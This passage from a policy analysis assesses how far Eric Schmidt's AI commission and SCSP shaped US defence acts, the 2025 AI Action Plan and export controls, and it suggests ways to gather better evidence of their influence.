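The same problem affects recent policy. The defence act for fiscal 2026 has 37 sections on AI, according to ETO's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4*. One orders security standards for the Pentagon's AI that will become binding on contractors, as Lawfare explains. SCSP's AGI memo had asked for security standards for AI developers. But Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, says in *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) that another section, on testing AI models, closely matches its own priorities. In *AFPI Priorities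 in the FY26 NDAA* (2025), the America First Policy Institute, which is close to President Trump, lists still more provisions that it had worked on. Groups with very different aims can therefore find something they wanted in the same law.

The language of the July 2025 AI Action Plan is much like that of Schmidt's commission. The plan argues that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards", as quoted by CSIS. But the White House received more than 10,000 public comments on the plan, according to a notice cited by the House Science Committee (2026). SCSP may have had more influence than most commenters, but similar language is weak evidence that it did.

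The commission probably had some effect. It timed its early advice to the 2020 budget and defence bills, according to NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations*. It also supplied draft legal text. Busy congressional offices are more likely to use proposals that arrive at the right time and in the right form. Schmidt, Work and colleagues presented the final report to two House subcommittees eleven days after it came out (*Joint Written Testimony*, 2021). Bajraktari said the commission would spend "an enormous amount of time socializing our recommendations" until it closed, Defense Daily reported. Its members were also trying to get specific proposals into the next defence act. SCSP can't promote a bill as freely because it is a private foundation.

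One way to separate influence from agreement is to look at the commission's most distinctive proposals. The National Technology Foundation and the White House council were never created, and the academy was much smaller than proposed. Chip subsidies, which had many other supporters, passed. This suggests that the commission mostly helped advance what Congress already wanted, with the research resource as the best exception. This is only a rough test, because the distinctive proposals were also expensive or difficult to set up.

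### What better evidence would look like

The easiest first step is to compare the commission's draft laws and executive orders line by line with the defence acts. An unusual definition or deadline that appeared first in the commission's draft and then in an act would be strong evidence of influence, but a shared phrase like "strategic competition" would prove little. Earlier bills would also need checking, since the commission may have copied from them, as it perhaps did with the 40% credit.

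Emails could show who asked for a change and what the text was beforehand. The Freedom of Information Act covers messages between SCSP and federal agencies, but not those held only by Congress or SCSP. Testimony from the officials who wrote the October 2022 rules would also help, especially from those who have never worked for Schmidt and have no reason to flatter him.

Following people who worked on both a proposal and the policy would also help. Jason Matheny, the former NSCAI commissioner and CSET director, is the most promising lead on export controls. He worked on technology and national security at the White House until mid-2022, shortly before the rules came out. If he carried the idea into government, Open Philanthropy would deserve at least as much credit as Schmidt, because it had paid for CSET's work.

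Public comments on regulations are easier to trace than private meetings. In July 2026 SCSP filed its *Response to the Office of Management and Budget's Proposed Rule*, on a plan to rewrite the general rules for federal grants. Anyone can compare the proposal, SCSP's comment and any final rule, and agencies usually explain how they dealt with the main comments.
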